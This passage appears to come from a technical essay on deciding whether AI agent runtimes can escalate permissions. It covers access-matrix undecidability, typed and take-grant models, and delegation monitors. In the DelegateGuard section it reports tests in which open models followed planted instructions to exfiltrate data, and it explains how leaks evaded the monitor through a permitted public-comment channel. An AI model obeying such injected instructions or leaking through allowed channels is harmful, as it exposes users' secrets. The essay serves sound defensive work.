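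The search may never stop on a safe system. Suppose the second instruction of the two-step machine moved right and returned to `start`. The machine would then mark cells forever, the matrix would gain a subagent at every step, and the search would never finish. A program could still recognize this system as safe by checking that none of its commands enters `final`, but no collection of such checks covers every safe system. Franco and Gershenson (2026) state in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that a set is decidable exactly when programs can list both its members and everything outside it. The search lists the unsafe systems. If another program could list the safe ones, running the two side by side would decide the question.

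This also limits what written proofs can do. In any format for safety certificates where a program can check each certificate and no unsafe system ever gets one, some safe systems have no certificate, however long the certificates may be. If every safe system had one, a program could list all the safe systems by going through every possible certificate, and no program can list them all. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) makes a similar argument about rulebooks for AI agents. Adding rules does not remove the limit, which applies even to an infinite rulebook if a program can list its rules.

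Stopping the search after a fixed number of rounds does not prove that the system is safe. No computable formula gives a maximum length for the shortest escalation. If one did, the program could stop at that length, and safety would be decidable. Even a small permission system can have a very long shortest escalation. Mathematicians proved in 2024 that a Turing machine with five working states and two symbols can take at most 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape before halting. Twenty commands are enough to encode a machine that reaches this maximum, even though its tape extends in both directions. The resulting permission system starts with one subject and has an escalation that a search would miss if it stopped after 47 million rounds.

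If an unfinished search has completed round n without finding an escalation, then no escalation of n or fewer commands exists. This settles the question for an agent whose runtime ends the session after n permission changes and then restores the starting permissions.

### Real systems are finite

No runtime can create subagents forever, because the computer would run out of memory. Harrison and colleagues raised this objection themselves and accepted that it makes safety decidable. If the runtime caps the number of subjects and objects, only finitely many matrices are possible, and a search that keeps a record of those it has visited must eventually finish. (The cap has to be on the total. A limit on depth alone does not give one, since an agent can start any number of subagents directly below itself.)

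"Eventually" may be a very long time. With 10 subjects, 20 objects (including the subjects) and 5 rights, the matrix has 200 cells and 2^1000 possible states, or about 10^301. Each additional subagent adds a row and a column, and the first one multiplies the number of possible states by 2^155.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is PSPACE-complete for systems with no create commands, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in PSPACE, including all of NP. This is a stronger result than showing that the number of possible matrices is large, since a clever method might skip nearly all of them. The proof reuses the Turing machine encoding. If a machine needs only a polynomial amount of tape, the starting matrix can include a subject for every cell, which makes GROW unnecessary.

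Escalations in a capped system can also be too long to write down. Suppose forty subagents in a row are each labelled `zero` or `one`, so that their labels form a binary counter. Each of forty commands changes one subagent's label from `zero` to `one` and resets all the subagents before it to `zero`, provided that they are all at `one`. A last command grants the dangerous capability once all forty labels are at `one`. Only one command applies at a time, so the only escalation takes more than a trillion commands, or about 35 years at a thousand per second. An operator could tolerate an escalation that slow, but would first have to know that no shorter one existed. The counter depends on deleting labels, which a monotone system cannot do. If such a system's matrix has room for only 1,000 rights, at most 1,000 steps can change anything.

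Franco and Gershenson found the same pattern for a different question, whether an agent will ever run a dangerous program. If the agent's context, values and running time are all limited, that question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, even for someone with a full description of the agent. In both cases the objection from finiteness is correct, but the computation may still need too much time or memory to finish.

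### The encoding is contrived

Undecidability only arises when one algorithm has to cover an infinite family of systems. For a single starting matrix and a single list of commands, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is correct. The theorem therefore does not show that any particular system is hard to analyze, and people do not write permission rules to imitate a Turing machine.

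Harrison and colleagues compared the situation with the grammars of programming languages. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows two readings of the same text, and no algorithm can detect this for every grammar. But people can write a grammar for the language Algol and prove that it is unambiguous. There is also an automatic test, known as LR(k). Any grammar that passes is certainly unambiguous, though some unambiguous grammars fail. Most programming languages have a grammar that passes, so the lack of a general algorithm is rarely a problem for language designers.

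The counterpart of the Algol proof for permissions is an invariant, a property that the starting matrix has and that no command can remove. Once PASS_KEY is removed, the company's system has the invariant that only Ops can read Key and Ops cannot write to Repo. The theorem implies only that no method can find a checkable invariant for every safe system.

An equivalent of LR(k) would be more useful to operators because it would automatically cover a large class of realistic systems. Harrison and colleagues thought one would be very difficult to find. They could offer only systems with a single operation per command, a class they called "not terribly realistic". Li and Tripunitara, in the later paper *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners decide who gets access to their resources. They argue that people had wrongly equated this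 style of access control with the 1976 model. They also give an algorithm that decides safety for Graham and Denning's older set of rules, with a running time that grows with the cube of the input's size.

A designer can also make the question trivial. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a system in which an agent may draft a policy, but only a separate subject can publish it, and no action open to the agent changes the published permissions. The agent can therefore never obtain a right that those permissions do not already grant. The paper calls this proof "shallow by design" because it removes an operation instead of analyzing one. The proof covers authorization and leaves open whether the agent can influence what gets published. In the paper's test of that channel without a filter, 75 of 90 single edits changed what the system authorized or the duties it imposed.

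## Limits on spawning subagents

Few operators can forbid all permission changes, because their agents need to start subagents and give them rights. But operators can restrict how agents do this. The undecidability proof relies on being able to create unlimited new subjects, and on commands that test several cells and make several changes at once. If the rules prohibit one of these, an algorithm may be able to answer the safety question.

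### Restrictions from the 1970s

If each command may contain only one primitive operation, deciding whether a system is unsafe is NP-complete. Tripunitara and Li showed that deciding whether anyone can get a right to one particular object is also NP-complete. These problems are hard when the list of commands can vary with the input. Harrison and colleagues noted that, for any fixed list, an algorithm can decide whether a system is unsafe in time polynomial in the size of the starting matrix.

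However, this restriction makes spawning almost useless. Sandhu (1992) points out in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* that a single operation can only create an empty row or column, with nothing to connect a child to its parent. In the two-agent company, SPAWN would have to be split into two commands, one that creates a subject and one that labels it a worker. Commands test only for rights that are present, and a new subject has none, so the labelling command could not pick it out and would have to work on any subject, including Lead. Once Lead has the label, Ops can pass it the key, and Lead can run its own code in production after three commands, without spawning a worker.

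An operator could instead start every agent in advance and ban creation. If commands can still delete rights, deciding whether permissions can escalate remains PSPACE-complete. This holds even for a fixed list of commands, because a single Turing machine with a polynomial amount of tape can solve a PSPACE-complete problem. The encoding turns that machine into one list of commands and puts its input in the starting matrix.

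Harrison and Ruzzo's limit of one condition per command makes the question decidable for monotone systems. Each new right then depends on only one earlier right, so an analyst can trace any escalation back along a single chain. But the limit rules out commands like DEPLOY, which requires one agent to hold two rights. Sandhu observed that many security policies need such rules, and found no natural and useful special case of the 1976 model in which safety is efficiently decidable.

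### Monotone systems with a fixed set of agents

Banning both deletion and creation makes the analysis much simpler. A program can try every command with every choice of subjects and objects, repeating until a full round adds nothing to the matrix.

The program must stop, because each right can be added to a cell only once. With R rights, S subjects and O objects, the matrix can hold at most R·S·O entries. Every round except the last adds at least one entry, so there are at most R·S·O + 1 rounds. The order of the commands doesn't matter, since a command that applies now will still apply after any others have run. The final matrix therefore contains every right that any sequence of commands could produce, and the operator can answer any safety question by looking it up there.

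The amount of computation depends mainly on how many parameters the commands have. Suppose a company has 40 agents, 60 other objects and 200 commands. If each command has three parameters, there are a million ways to fill them in, so a round takes 200 million checks, which a laptop can easily do. If a command has ten parameters, there are 10^20 ways to fill them in, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

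A cleverer method might avoid most of these checks, but probably not in every case. Consider a rule that lets four agents approve a release if each of them vouches for all the others:

```
command QUORUM(a, b, c, d)
  if   vouches in (a, b)
  and  vouches in (a, c)
  and  vouches in (a, d)
  and  vouches in (b, c)
  and  vouches in (b, d)
  and  vouches in (c, d)
  then enter approved into (a, a)
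```

If vouching is always mutual and nobody vouches for itself, `approved` can appear exactly when the company has four agents who all vouch for one another. Finding such a group of k members in a network is the k-clique problem, which is NP-complete when k is part of the input. Harrison and colleagues used a command of this form, with k parameters, to prove that their one-operation systems are hard to analyze. The command creates and deletes nothing, so a long parameter list is enough to make the analysis hard again. For a fixed k, the analysis still takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with k.

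### Deletions that the analysis can ignore

Most runtimes remove rights, but Sandhu argues that an analyst can ignore a deletion if someone can undo it by granting the right again, and that this is by far the most common kind of revocation. Similarly, an analyst can ignore the end of a subagent if its parent can start an identical one.

Some deletions are not reversible in this way. Sandhu gives two examples: a transfer, in which the giver loses the right it passes on, and a right that expires after a fixed number of uses. An agent runtime has the second kind if a user can approve a tool call for a single use. Ignoring these deletions can cause false alarms, because both parties to a transfer keep the right in the analysis. Ignoring them does not hide any escalation, since no command can require that a right be absent.

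### Agents with fixed types

Sandhu's typed access matrix allows creation but controls which subjects can create which others. Every subject and object gets a permanent type when it is created. The operator fixes the list of types in advance, and each command specifies the type of every parameter. The 1976 model amounts to the special case with two types, subject and object.

The company needs the types `lead`, `ops`, `worker`, `repo`, `key` and `server`. They replace the labels `delegate` and `worker`, and the commands no longer need to mention Repo, Key and Server by name:

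```
command SPAWN_L(p: lead, c: worker)
  create subject c of type worker
  enter parent into (p, c)

command SPAWN_O(p: ops, c: worker)
  create subject c of type worker
  enter parent into (p, c)

command PASS_WRITE(g: lead, w: worker, r: repo)
  if   write in (g, r)
  then enter write into (w, r)

command PASS_KEY(g: ops, w: worker, k: key)
  if   read in (g, k)
  then enter read into (w, k)

command READY(w: worker, r: repo, k: key)
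  if   write in (w, r)
  and  read in (w, k)
  then enter ready into (w, w)

command RELEASE(w: worker, s: server)
  if   ready in (w, w)
  then enter run into (w, s)
```

READY and RELEASE together replace DEPLOY, which would need four parameters now that the repository, key and server are no longer fixed names. READY checks the two rights and leaves a mark, and RELEASE checks for that mark. Lead and operations agents have their own copies of these two commands. No command now has more than three parameters.

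Splitting QUORUM is harder because a cell relates only two subjects, so it cannot record that three particular agents all vouch for one another. The operator would have to create a new subject for each trio. Sandhu proved that three-parameter commands can express every monotone system, but the rewritten system may need many extra subjects.

The types also determine a creation graph. It has an arrow from type u to type v if some command takes an existing entity of type u as a parameter and creates an entity of type v. The company's graph has two arrows, from `lead` to `worker` and from `ops` to `worker`. A graph is acyclic if following the arrows never leads back to a type already visited. Sandhu proved that safety is decidable for every monotone system with an acyclic creation graph.

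### Why a few workers can stand for all of them

The company can still create any number of workers, so the analysis has to show that only a few of them matter. Sandhu's method, called unfolding, has three steps:

1. Put the creating commands in order, so that any command that creates a type comes before the commands that use that type as a parent.
2. Go through the list once, applying each command once to every possible combination of parents.
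3. Apply the other commands until nothing changes.

The second step requires creation to be unconditional, as it is in SPAWN_L and SPAWN_O. An operator can always arrange this by splitting a conditional command in two. One command creates an inert child and records its parents. The other marks the child as alive if the original conditions hold. Every other command accepts only parameters marked as alive.

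The second step also finishes, because no creating command can produce new parents for itself or for a command earlier in the list.

One child per combination of parents is enough. If Lead spawns a thousand workers, they all have the same pedigree, which is Sandhu's term for the command that created a subject together with the pedigrees of its parents. In any escalation that involves these workers, a single representative can replace them all. The representative collects every right that any of them received, so every condition that held before still holds, and the escalation also works in the unfolded system.

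In symbols, let p(x) be the representative with the same pedigree as x, let h be any matrix the real system can reach, and let m be the final matrix of the unfolded system. For every subject s and object o:

h[s, o] ⊆ m[p(s), p(o)]

The analysis causes no false alarms of its own, because every step of the unfolding is a command the agents could run. It also covers subjects that do not exist at the start, which matters here because the company's escalation ends with a new worker.

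### Letting agents pass rights only to their own workers

The company's unfolded system has two workers: WL, spawned by the lead agent, and WO, spawned by the operations agent. The table shows the rights each agent ends up with under the current rules, and under a stricter version in which agents may pass rights only to workers they spawned.

| Agent | Passing to any worker | Passing to own workers only |
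|---|---|---|
| Lead | write to Repo | write to Repo |
| Ops | read Key | read Key |
| WL | write to Repo, read Key, run on Server | write to Repo |
| WO | write to Repo, read Key, run on Server | read Key |

Under the current rules, both workers receive both rights in the first round, then `ready`, then `run`. The stricter version adds the condition `parent in (g, w)` to PASS_WRITE and PASS_KEY. With this condition, neither worker has both rights after one round, and nothing further can happen. The company is therefore safe no matter how many workers its agents start.

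This repair works because each worker has exactly one parent and no command can add another. It would fail if the two agents could create a worker jointly, since both could then pass it their rights. The repair also prevents the company from giving both rights to one worker for a legitimate task.

### When workers can start lead agents

Now suppose the company lets workers start lead agents of their own, to manage large tasks:

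```
command SPAWN_LEAD(p: worker, c: lead)
  create subject c of type lead
  enter parent into (p, c)
```

The creation graph now has a cycle because a `lead` agent can start a `worker`, which can start another `lead`, and so on. Each agent has a different pedigree, so the unfolding never finishes.

With the stricter passing rules, the company is still safe. A new lead agent starts without access to Repo or Key, and no command gives it any, so it has nothing to pass on. But the unfolding is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer, so someone has to find an argument like this one for each set of rules, and a small change to the rules can invalidate it. For example, if every new lead agent came with write access to Repo and inherited its parent's rights, a worker with the key could start a lead agent that held both.

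No algorithm can decide safety for all systems with creation cycles, because these systems can encode Post's tile puzzle, which is undecidable. The encoding uses a cycle of length one, in which subjects of a single type create more subjects of that type.

However, Sandhu identified an exception in two closely related models, where an agent may create others of its own type if the creation is "attenuating", meaning roughly that the child is no more powerful than its parent. The safety algorithm then needs only small changes. Sandhu states that the typed matrix allows a similar exception but omits the details. A general-purpose subagent that starts further general-purpose subagents might qualify if each child began with no more rights than its parent.

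A depth limit also restores the guarantee. The operator can give each role a separate type at each depth, such as `lead-0`, `worker-1` and `lead-2`. Every arrow then points to a greater depth, so there can be no cycles. Agents may still start any number of children, because children with the same pedigree share a representative. If every agent can start three kinds of subagent and the limit is five levels, one initial agent unfolds into 363 subagents. With ten kinds, it unfolds into 111,110.

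### What the polynomial bound covers

Sandhu proved that safety is decidable in time polynomial in the size of the starting matrix for acyclic monotone systems whose commands have at most three parameters. Without the limit on parameters, deciding safety is NP-hard. The two results measure size differently, because the polynomial bound holds the commands and types fixed while the starting matrix grows, but the NP-hardness proof relies on a command that grows with the problem.

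Adding types can therefore make the unfolded system very large, even with only three parameters. If there are ten types and each may create every later one, a single agent of the first type unfolds into 511 descendants. With twenty types, it unfolds into 524,287. The clique problem can also return if there is one type for pairs of agents, another for trios, and so on. Each command builds a larger team from a smaller team and one more agent, so it needs only three parameters and the creation graph has no cycle, but the unfolded system contains every possible team. An operator should count the agents in the unfolded system before relying on the bound.

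Sandhu sees "compelling evidence" that these systems are adequate for practical monotone policies. The paper works through one policy in detail, a military rule that the author of a document controls who may read it. If Tom lets Dick read a document, Dick's programs must not copy it for Harry. Dick therefore receives a right to start a confined subject that can read the document, but he cannot use that right to open the document himself. The subject's type prevents it from ever writing to or creating anything. The policy takes seven commands with at most three parameters each, and the four that revoke access are reversible. An operator could define a read-only subagent in the same way, but the protection would be weaker in a runtime like Claude Code because a subagent there returns a summary to its parent.

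### Depth and type limits in agent runtimes

Some runtimes in 2026 already limit subagents by depth. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime, a subagent gets tools for starting and inspecting children only if it is below the maximum depth. By default, each agent may also have at most five active children. This prevents a sudden flood of subagents, but only the depth limit is useful for the analysis, because a finished child makes room for another and the limit on active children therefore does not cap the total.

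OpenClaw records a subagent's role when the subagent starts, but the current depth limit takes precedence. If someone raises the limit, existing subagents can gain the tools to spawn their own subagents. A role is therefore not a fixed type in Sandhu's sense, although depth can serve as one. The analyst should assume the highest limit anyone can set.

Claude Code lets subagents nest up to five levels deep, and each agent's definition lists the kinds of subagent it may start, according to *Claude Code v2.1.172*, an article about the release that let subagents start subagents. In the article's example, `triage-lead` may start `repro-runner` and `log-summariser`. An operator can draw the creation graph from these lists. If the lists form a cycle, the depth cap still keeps the graph's unfolding finite.

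However, the typed matrix requires a fixed list of types, and Claude can write a new subagent definition during a session. The analyst could add one type to represent any definition the agent might write, with the widest tools and permissions such a file can grant. The analyst's model also has to match the installed version. When nesting was introduced, the blog claudefa.st noticed that Anthropic's documentation still said in three places that it was impossible. An operator who relied on those pages would have left subagents spawned by other subagents out of the analysis.

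*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that does not tie an agent's authority to its type. It treats agents like operating-system processes, which can start children, copy themselves or load a different image. An image sets an agent's prompt and initial tools, so loading another one can change what the agent asks to do, but it does not widen the agent's authority over existing resources. An image can list the permissions it needs, but the runtime uses the list only for diagnosis and does not grant them. The operator can also limit permissions for a whole task, and children inherit that limit and can only tighten it. An analyst could use these limits in place of types to bound the permissions that later generations may hold.

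Sandhu's theorem no longer applies if an agent's type determines its rights and can change while the agent runs. *Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model* (Soshi, 2000) extends the typed matrix to cover such changes. The extended model can also describe some non-monotone systems, such as one in which an agent loses access to the deploy key when it takes on a new role.

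## Rules for delegating rights

Sandhu made the safety question decidable by restricting which agents may create which others. The take-grant model instead allows free creation and fixes the rules by which rights pass between agents. Researchers developed it in response to the 1976 undecidability result, and *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that a program can analyze it in linear time.

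### Four rules

The take-grant model is the access matrix drawn as a graph. Subjects and objects are points, and an arrow from x to y lists the rights x holds to y. Two special rights, `take` and `grant`, control how all the others spread. There are only four rules, and in each of them x must be a subject:

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| take | x holds `take` over y, and y holds a right to z | x gets that right to z |
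| grant | x holds `grant` over y, and x holds a right to z | y gets that right to z |
| create | none | x creates a new subject or object, with any rights it likes over it |
| remove | x holds a right to y | x gives up that right |

Suppose the company's operations agent can read the deploy key and holds `grant` over a worker W, while the lead agent holds `take` over the same worker. The lead agent gets the key in two steps:

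1. Ops grants W the right to read Key.
2. Lead takes the right to read Key from W.

Lead can already write to the repository, so it now meets both conditions for deploying its own code. The worker does nothing in either step, so a passive object, such as a shared store of credentials, could take its place.

### Why links carry rights both ways

An operator might expect a `grant` link to carry rights only from parent to subagent. But suppose that a parent holds `grant` over its subagent, and the subagent has obtained the right to read the key from someone else. If both cooperate, the right can travel up the link:

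1. The parent creates an object, Box, and keeps `take` and `grant` over it.
2. The parent grants the subagent the right `grant` over Box.
3. The subagent grants Box the right to read the key.
4. The parent takes that right from Box.

A `take` link is reversible in the same way. The subagent creates Box, the parent takes `grant` over Box from the subagent and uses it to put a right into Box, and the subagent takes the right out. In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, Bishop concludes that the direction of a link between two subjects doesn't matter, nor does whether its label is `take` or `grant`.

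A group of subjects joined by such links is called an island, and any member can obtain a right that another member holds. If every parent keeps `take` or `grant` over the subagents it starts, a lead agent and all its descendants form one island. Because the analysis assumes that every agent may cooperate, giving the key to one trusted subagent amounts to giving it to every agent in the island.

To make a link one-way, the runtime has to block one of the four steps. The simplest method is to fix a subagent's rights when it starts and give it no command for passing them on, which blocks step 3. A subagent can still read the key and send the text to its parent. Bishop gives a second set of rules for such flows of information. Under one of them, if x may read a file and z may write to it, information can pass from z to x even though no right has moved.

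### Checking the condition in linear time

If every point in the graph is a subject, x can get a right to y exactly when some subject holds that right and a path of `take` and `grant` arrows connects that subject to x. The directions of the arrows don't matter.

Passive objects complicate this, since they cannot carry out their part of the Box procedure. If a path between two subjects runs only through objects, it carries rights in just two cases:

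- All its arrows are `take` arrows that point the same way.
- It has a single `grant` arrow, pointing either way, and any other arrows are `take` arrows that lead towards it from the two ends.

Such a path is called a bridge. The path from Lead through W to Ops is a bridge of the second kind, with one `take` arrow on Lead's side and none on Ops's side. If Lead and Ops both held `take` over a passive store, both could take rights from it but neither could put one in, so the store would not connect them.

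The full condition for sharing a right is therefore a chain of islands and bridges between a holder and a recipient. If the holder is passive, some subject in the chain must be able to fetch the right along a line of `take` arrows. If the recipient is passive, some subject must be able to deliver the right along `take` arrows followed by one `grant` arrow.

This condition depends only on the starting graph, so a program can check it without trying sequences of rules. It can search outwards from the recipient, noting at each point how much of a bridge it has crossed. A bridge has only a few stages, so the search visits each point and arrow at most a fixed number of times, and its running time is linear in the size of the graph.

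The search can leave out subjects and objects that do not exist yet. A new point is connected to the rest of the graph only through its creator, and Bishop's proof shows that the creator can take its place. The search can also ignore the remove rule, because that rule never adds an arrow.

Agents in this model can start agents of their own kind without limit, which would create a cycle in Sandhu's creation graph. The analysis is still easy because the operator cannot add to the four rules. None of them can express DEPLOY, which turns rights to two objects into a right to a third, so the analysis can follow each right separately.

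### Theft and conspiracy

An agent can sometimes get a right even though everyone who holds that right refuses to grant it. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, calls this theft and proves that the thief must be able to get `take` over someone who holds the right. In the company's graph, nobody holds any right over Ops. No rule can produce a right over an existing subject unless somebody already has that right, so nobody can take the key from Ops. But if Lead had started Ops and kept `take` over it, Lead could steal the key in one step.

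Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread. In the company's case, it is two. If Ops held `take` over the worker instead of `grant`, the worker would also have to act, by creating a Box, and the number would rise to three. The number of operations in Snyder's method grows with the square of the number of subjects, so forty agents require very little computation.

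An operator can use the count to see how many agents an attacker would have to manipulate, though agents running on the same model may all follow the same planted instruction.

### Attenuation

The take and grant rules obey attenuation, which means nobody may pass on rights they don't hold. Lead still got the key because attenuation limits which rights can be passed along a chain of delegations, but not who eventually receives them.

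To apply the rule to agents, one has to define when one grant is narrower than another. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give a grant four parts that matter for this:

- C is the set of effects it permits, such as sending a certain file to a certain person.
- O is the set of obligations that someone must meet first, such as a completed review.
- X is the set of constraints on which sources of information may settle choices that the grant leaves open.
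- Δ is the condition under which the grant is valid, such as a deadline or a limit on further delegation.

A grant γ′ is no wider than a grant γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, when all of the following hold:

C′ ⊆ C,  O ⊆ O′,  X ⊆ X′,  Δ′ ⇒ Δ

A delegator may remove effects and add obligations, constraints and conditions. For example, an agent's grant might let it write to the repository until 18:00, provided a review has been done. The agent could then let a worker write there until 17:00, provided both a review and a test run have been done. It could not let the worker write until 19:00, because a time before 19:00 is not always before 18:00.

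Wei and Xiong's theorem states that if every delegation obeys this order, and the runtime verifies each grant and checks each call against it, then no grant in any chain exceeds the root grant γ₀ from which the chain began. The proof is by induction on the number of delegations:

1. With no delegations, the only grant is γ₀. Every set contains itself and every condition implies itself, so γ₀ ≤ γ₀.
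2. Suppose that γₙ ≤ γ₀ after n delegations, and the holder of γₙ issues γₙ₊₁ ≤ γₙ. Then Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ Cₙ ⊆ C₀, so the new grant permits no effect that the root does not. Similarly, O₀ ⊆ Oₙ ⊆ Oₙ₊₁ and X₀ ⊆ Xₙ ⊆ Xₙ₊₁, so it keeps all the root's obligations and constraints. Finally, Δₙ₊₁ implies Δₙ, which implies Δ₀. Hence γₙ₊₁ ≤ γ₀.
3. The runtime permits a call only if its effects lie within the grant that the agent presents. That grant is no wider than γ₀, so every permitted effect is in C₀.

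If agents can get rights only through delegation, this rule makes escalation analysis almost trivial. The operator checks whether any root grant includes the dangerous capability. If none does, no amount of spawning or delegating can produce it, even if agents keep starting others of their own kind forever.

It does not cover a command like DEPLOY, which creates a right that neither of the original grants contained. It also does not stop one agent from collecting rights through separate chains, each of which stays within its own root. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) describes a model that limits this by requiring each request to rely on one named delegation path, so that an agent cannot silently combine unrelated paths to gain permissions.

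Quantities need a separate check, because comparing sets of rights does not add up quantities across grants. If a grant allows one purchase, its holder can give two subagents permission for one purchase each. Both grants pass the set comparison, but together the subagents can buy two things. Wei and Xiong therefore also require a shared ledger, in which the runtime reserves part of the budget before each call.

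Step 3 of the proof depends on knowing what each call can do, so Wei and Xiong assume that every tool comes with a signed description of all its possible effects, which they acknowledge is hard to guarantee for outside services. If a description omits an effect, the runtime can permit a call that exceeds the root grant. Checking the chain itself is fast, and they cite a system that verifies delegations between agents in about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

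### DelegateGuard's five-part rule

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a working monitor that applies a similar order. An agent holds a capability token tied to a grant, and it can create a token for another agent only if the new grant passes five tests. In their example, an orchestrator is summarizing a confidential contract and wants a second agent to format the summary:

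| Part of the grant | Test | Orchestrator | Formatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | the same or a sub-purpose | summarize the contract | format the summary |
| Labels on the data it may carry | subset | confidential contract text | confidential contract text |
| Operations | subset | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
| Destinations | subset | the user, internal systems | the user |
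| Remaining delegation depth | strictly lower | d | at most d − 1 |

If the contract contains a hidden instruction to send its clauses to an outside web address, the formatter may well try to follow it. The monitor blocks the attempt because that address is not among the formatter's allowed destinations. It would also block the orchestrator from creating a token that included the address.

The first four tests allow a child grant to equal its parent, as Wei and Xiong's order does. The depth test requires the child's depth to be lower than its parent's, so a root grant with depth 3 allows at most three delegations in a row. The depth test doesn't limit how many agents each holder may delegate to.

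Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 45 tasks with planted instructions. The models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 cases respectively, and the monitor blocked all of them. The monitor was bound to block them because every attack required something that the grant did not include, but the result illustrates how little the guarantee depends on the model's judgement.

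Two other tests showed the limits of the guarantee. In one, the root grant included an extra outside address "for convenience", and 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded without breaking any delegation rule. The other used the original root grants in longer conversations, where the monitor reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to 9. All 9 came from a code-review task whose agent had permission to post public comments and could include the secret in one. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and volume of what agents send.

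### Delegation with conditions and depth limits

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, don't compare a child's grant with its parent's. They add agents to an organisation's existing permission graph and look for a valid route each time an agent asks for access. An agent may open a file only if three things are true:

- Some human user has permission to open it.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that user to the agent.
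- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the file, such as the relevant project.

By their soundness theorem, no agent gets access without all three. Each delegation can carry a condition, such as an expiry time or a requirement to be on the company network, and the system checks these conditions at every request.

A delegation can also have a depth bound K. If K is 0, the agent cannot delegate further, and if K is 1, it can delegate one level further. To enforce a small bound, the designer can split the delegation relation into a separate relation for each level. Similarly, an operator can give each role a separate type at each depth. The theorem holds without a depth bound, but a bound is useful because it keeps authority close to the person who granted it.

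The three conditions limit an agent to what its human user may do, but not to what its parent agent may do. Suppose Alice can open the contracts and payroll folders. She delegates to a planning agent whose session covers only contracts, and the planner delegates to a reading agent whose session covers payroll. The reader can then open payroll files that the planner cannot. The theorem still holds, because Alice has permission, the chain is valid and the reader is in scope, but rights are not attenuated from one agent to the next. Ibrahim and Li let the policy designer define when one scope is narrower than another, so an analyst using their design should find out who can place a session in a scope. In DelegateGuard, the subset tests would prevent the planner from giving the reader rights that the planner lacked.

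Evaluating the whole chain at every request takes little time. In tests with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds.

### What revocation and expiry do to the proof

Revocation and expiry only remove permitted effects, so the upper bound in Wei and Xiong's theorem still holds. An operator can therefore ignore them when looking for escalations, as with deletions in Sandhu's model.

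However, the induction compares each grant with its parent as it was at delegation. Suppose a root grant allows reading and writing, its holder lets a worker write, and the operator then narrows the root to reading only. The worker's grant is still within the old root but exceeds the new one. To keep every agent within the current root, the runtime must check the whole chain each time an agent acts. DelegateGuard does this for revocation by refusing an action if any grant above it in the chain has been revoked. In one test, five workers woke up after the user had cancelled their tasks. DelegateGuard stopped all five, while a fixed list of allowed destinations let them all proceed.

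Expiry fits into the order on grants more easily. A child's validity condition must imply its parent's, so the child's deadline can't be later than the parent's. DelegateGuard's prototype has no expiry times, but they could be a sixth part of the rule. In Ibrahim and Li's system, an expired delegation cuts off every agent that depends on it, unless another valid chain remains.

A token that lasts several minutes may give software too much time to act. An agent that makes ten calls a second with a five-minute token can make up to 3,000 calls after the operator decides to stop it, if the token stays valid until its deadline. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports a proof by Parakhin that limiting the number of uses caps unauthorised calls regardless of the agent's speed. With a limit of 20 uses, the agent can make at most 20 unauthorised calls.

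A programming language can tie a token's lifetime to a piece of code. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents write their actions as programs in a restricted form of Scala. A program might receive a token for a folder that is valid only inside one block of code. The compiler tracks which values hold the token and rejects the program before it runs if any of them could leave the block, so the agent cannot save the token for later.

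### Why the current permissions are not enough

Revoking a grant may not end an agent's access if the agent has received the same right from another source. Suppose an organisation grants an export right to Agent 1, which passes it to Agent 2. If the organisation then revokes its grant to Agent 1, Agent 2 also loses the right, unless the organisation had granted it to Agent 2 directly as well. The access matrix before the revocation is the same with or without that direct grant.

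Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ResidualAuth* to show that a runtime must record who granted what to whom. They prove that N agents can have at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different grant histories that let the same agents reach the same others through delegations, yet lead to different decisions after some later revocations. The proof starts with a chain of grants that runs from the organisation through every agent in turn. Adding a direct grant that skips ahead in the chain doesn't change who can reach whom, but it determines whether its recipient keeps access once the other routes to that recipient are gone. The runtime therefore needs at least N(N−1)/2 bits to tell these histories apart. For forty agents, that is 780 bits, or less than 100 bytes, so the record takes little storage.

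Relying on a model to remember the grants is riskier. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models short extracts from the event history and asked about pairs of cases like the one above. With only the extracts, no model got both cases right in more than 2 of 16 pairs. When the researchers also supplied the correct current decision, each model got 15 or 16 pairs right.

Runtimes also differ in how they treat grants that have lost their support. A cascading runtime deletes them. Choi and colleagues also consider a runtime that keeps them, so the grants take effect again if their source regains the right. In such a runtime, an organisation that reinstates Agent 1 after an incident would also reinstate every agent to which Agent 1 had delegated, perhaps without meaning to. The VERA system described by Zhou and Zhang revokes individual links, and a shared agent keeps its access as long as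 at least one independent path remains.

### Policies that several parties write

So far, one operator has set all the rules. In trust management, several organisations each publish their own policy statements, and one may rely on another's decisions. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, study what can happen to such a policy when other parties change their statements. They use a family of languages called RT, which they introduced in *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework*. In these languages, each party defines its own roles, and a policy contains four kinds of statement:

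| Statement | Who it adds |
|---|---|
| Company.reviewer ← Ana | Ana |
| Company.reviewer ← Partner.engineer | everyone whom Partner lists as an engineer |
| Company.deployer ← Company.reviewer ∩ Company.oncall | everyone who is both a reviewer and on call |
| Company.helper ← Company.agent.subagent | everyone whom any of the company's agents lists as its own subagent |

The third statement is an intersection and the fourth is a linked role. A linked role suits agents because the company doesn't need to know the subagents' names in advance.

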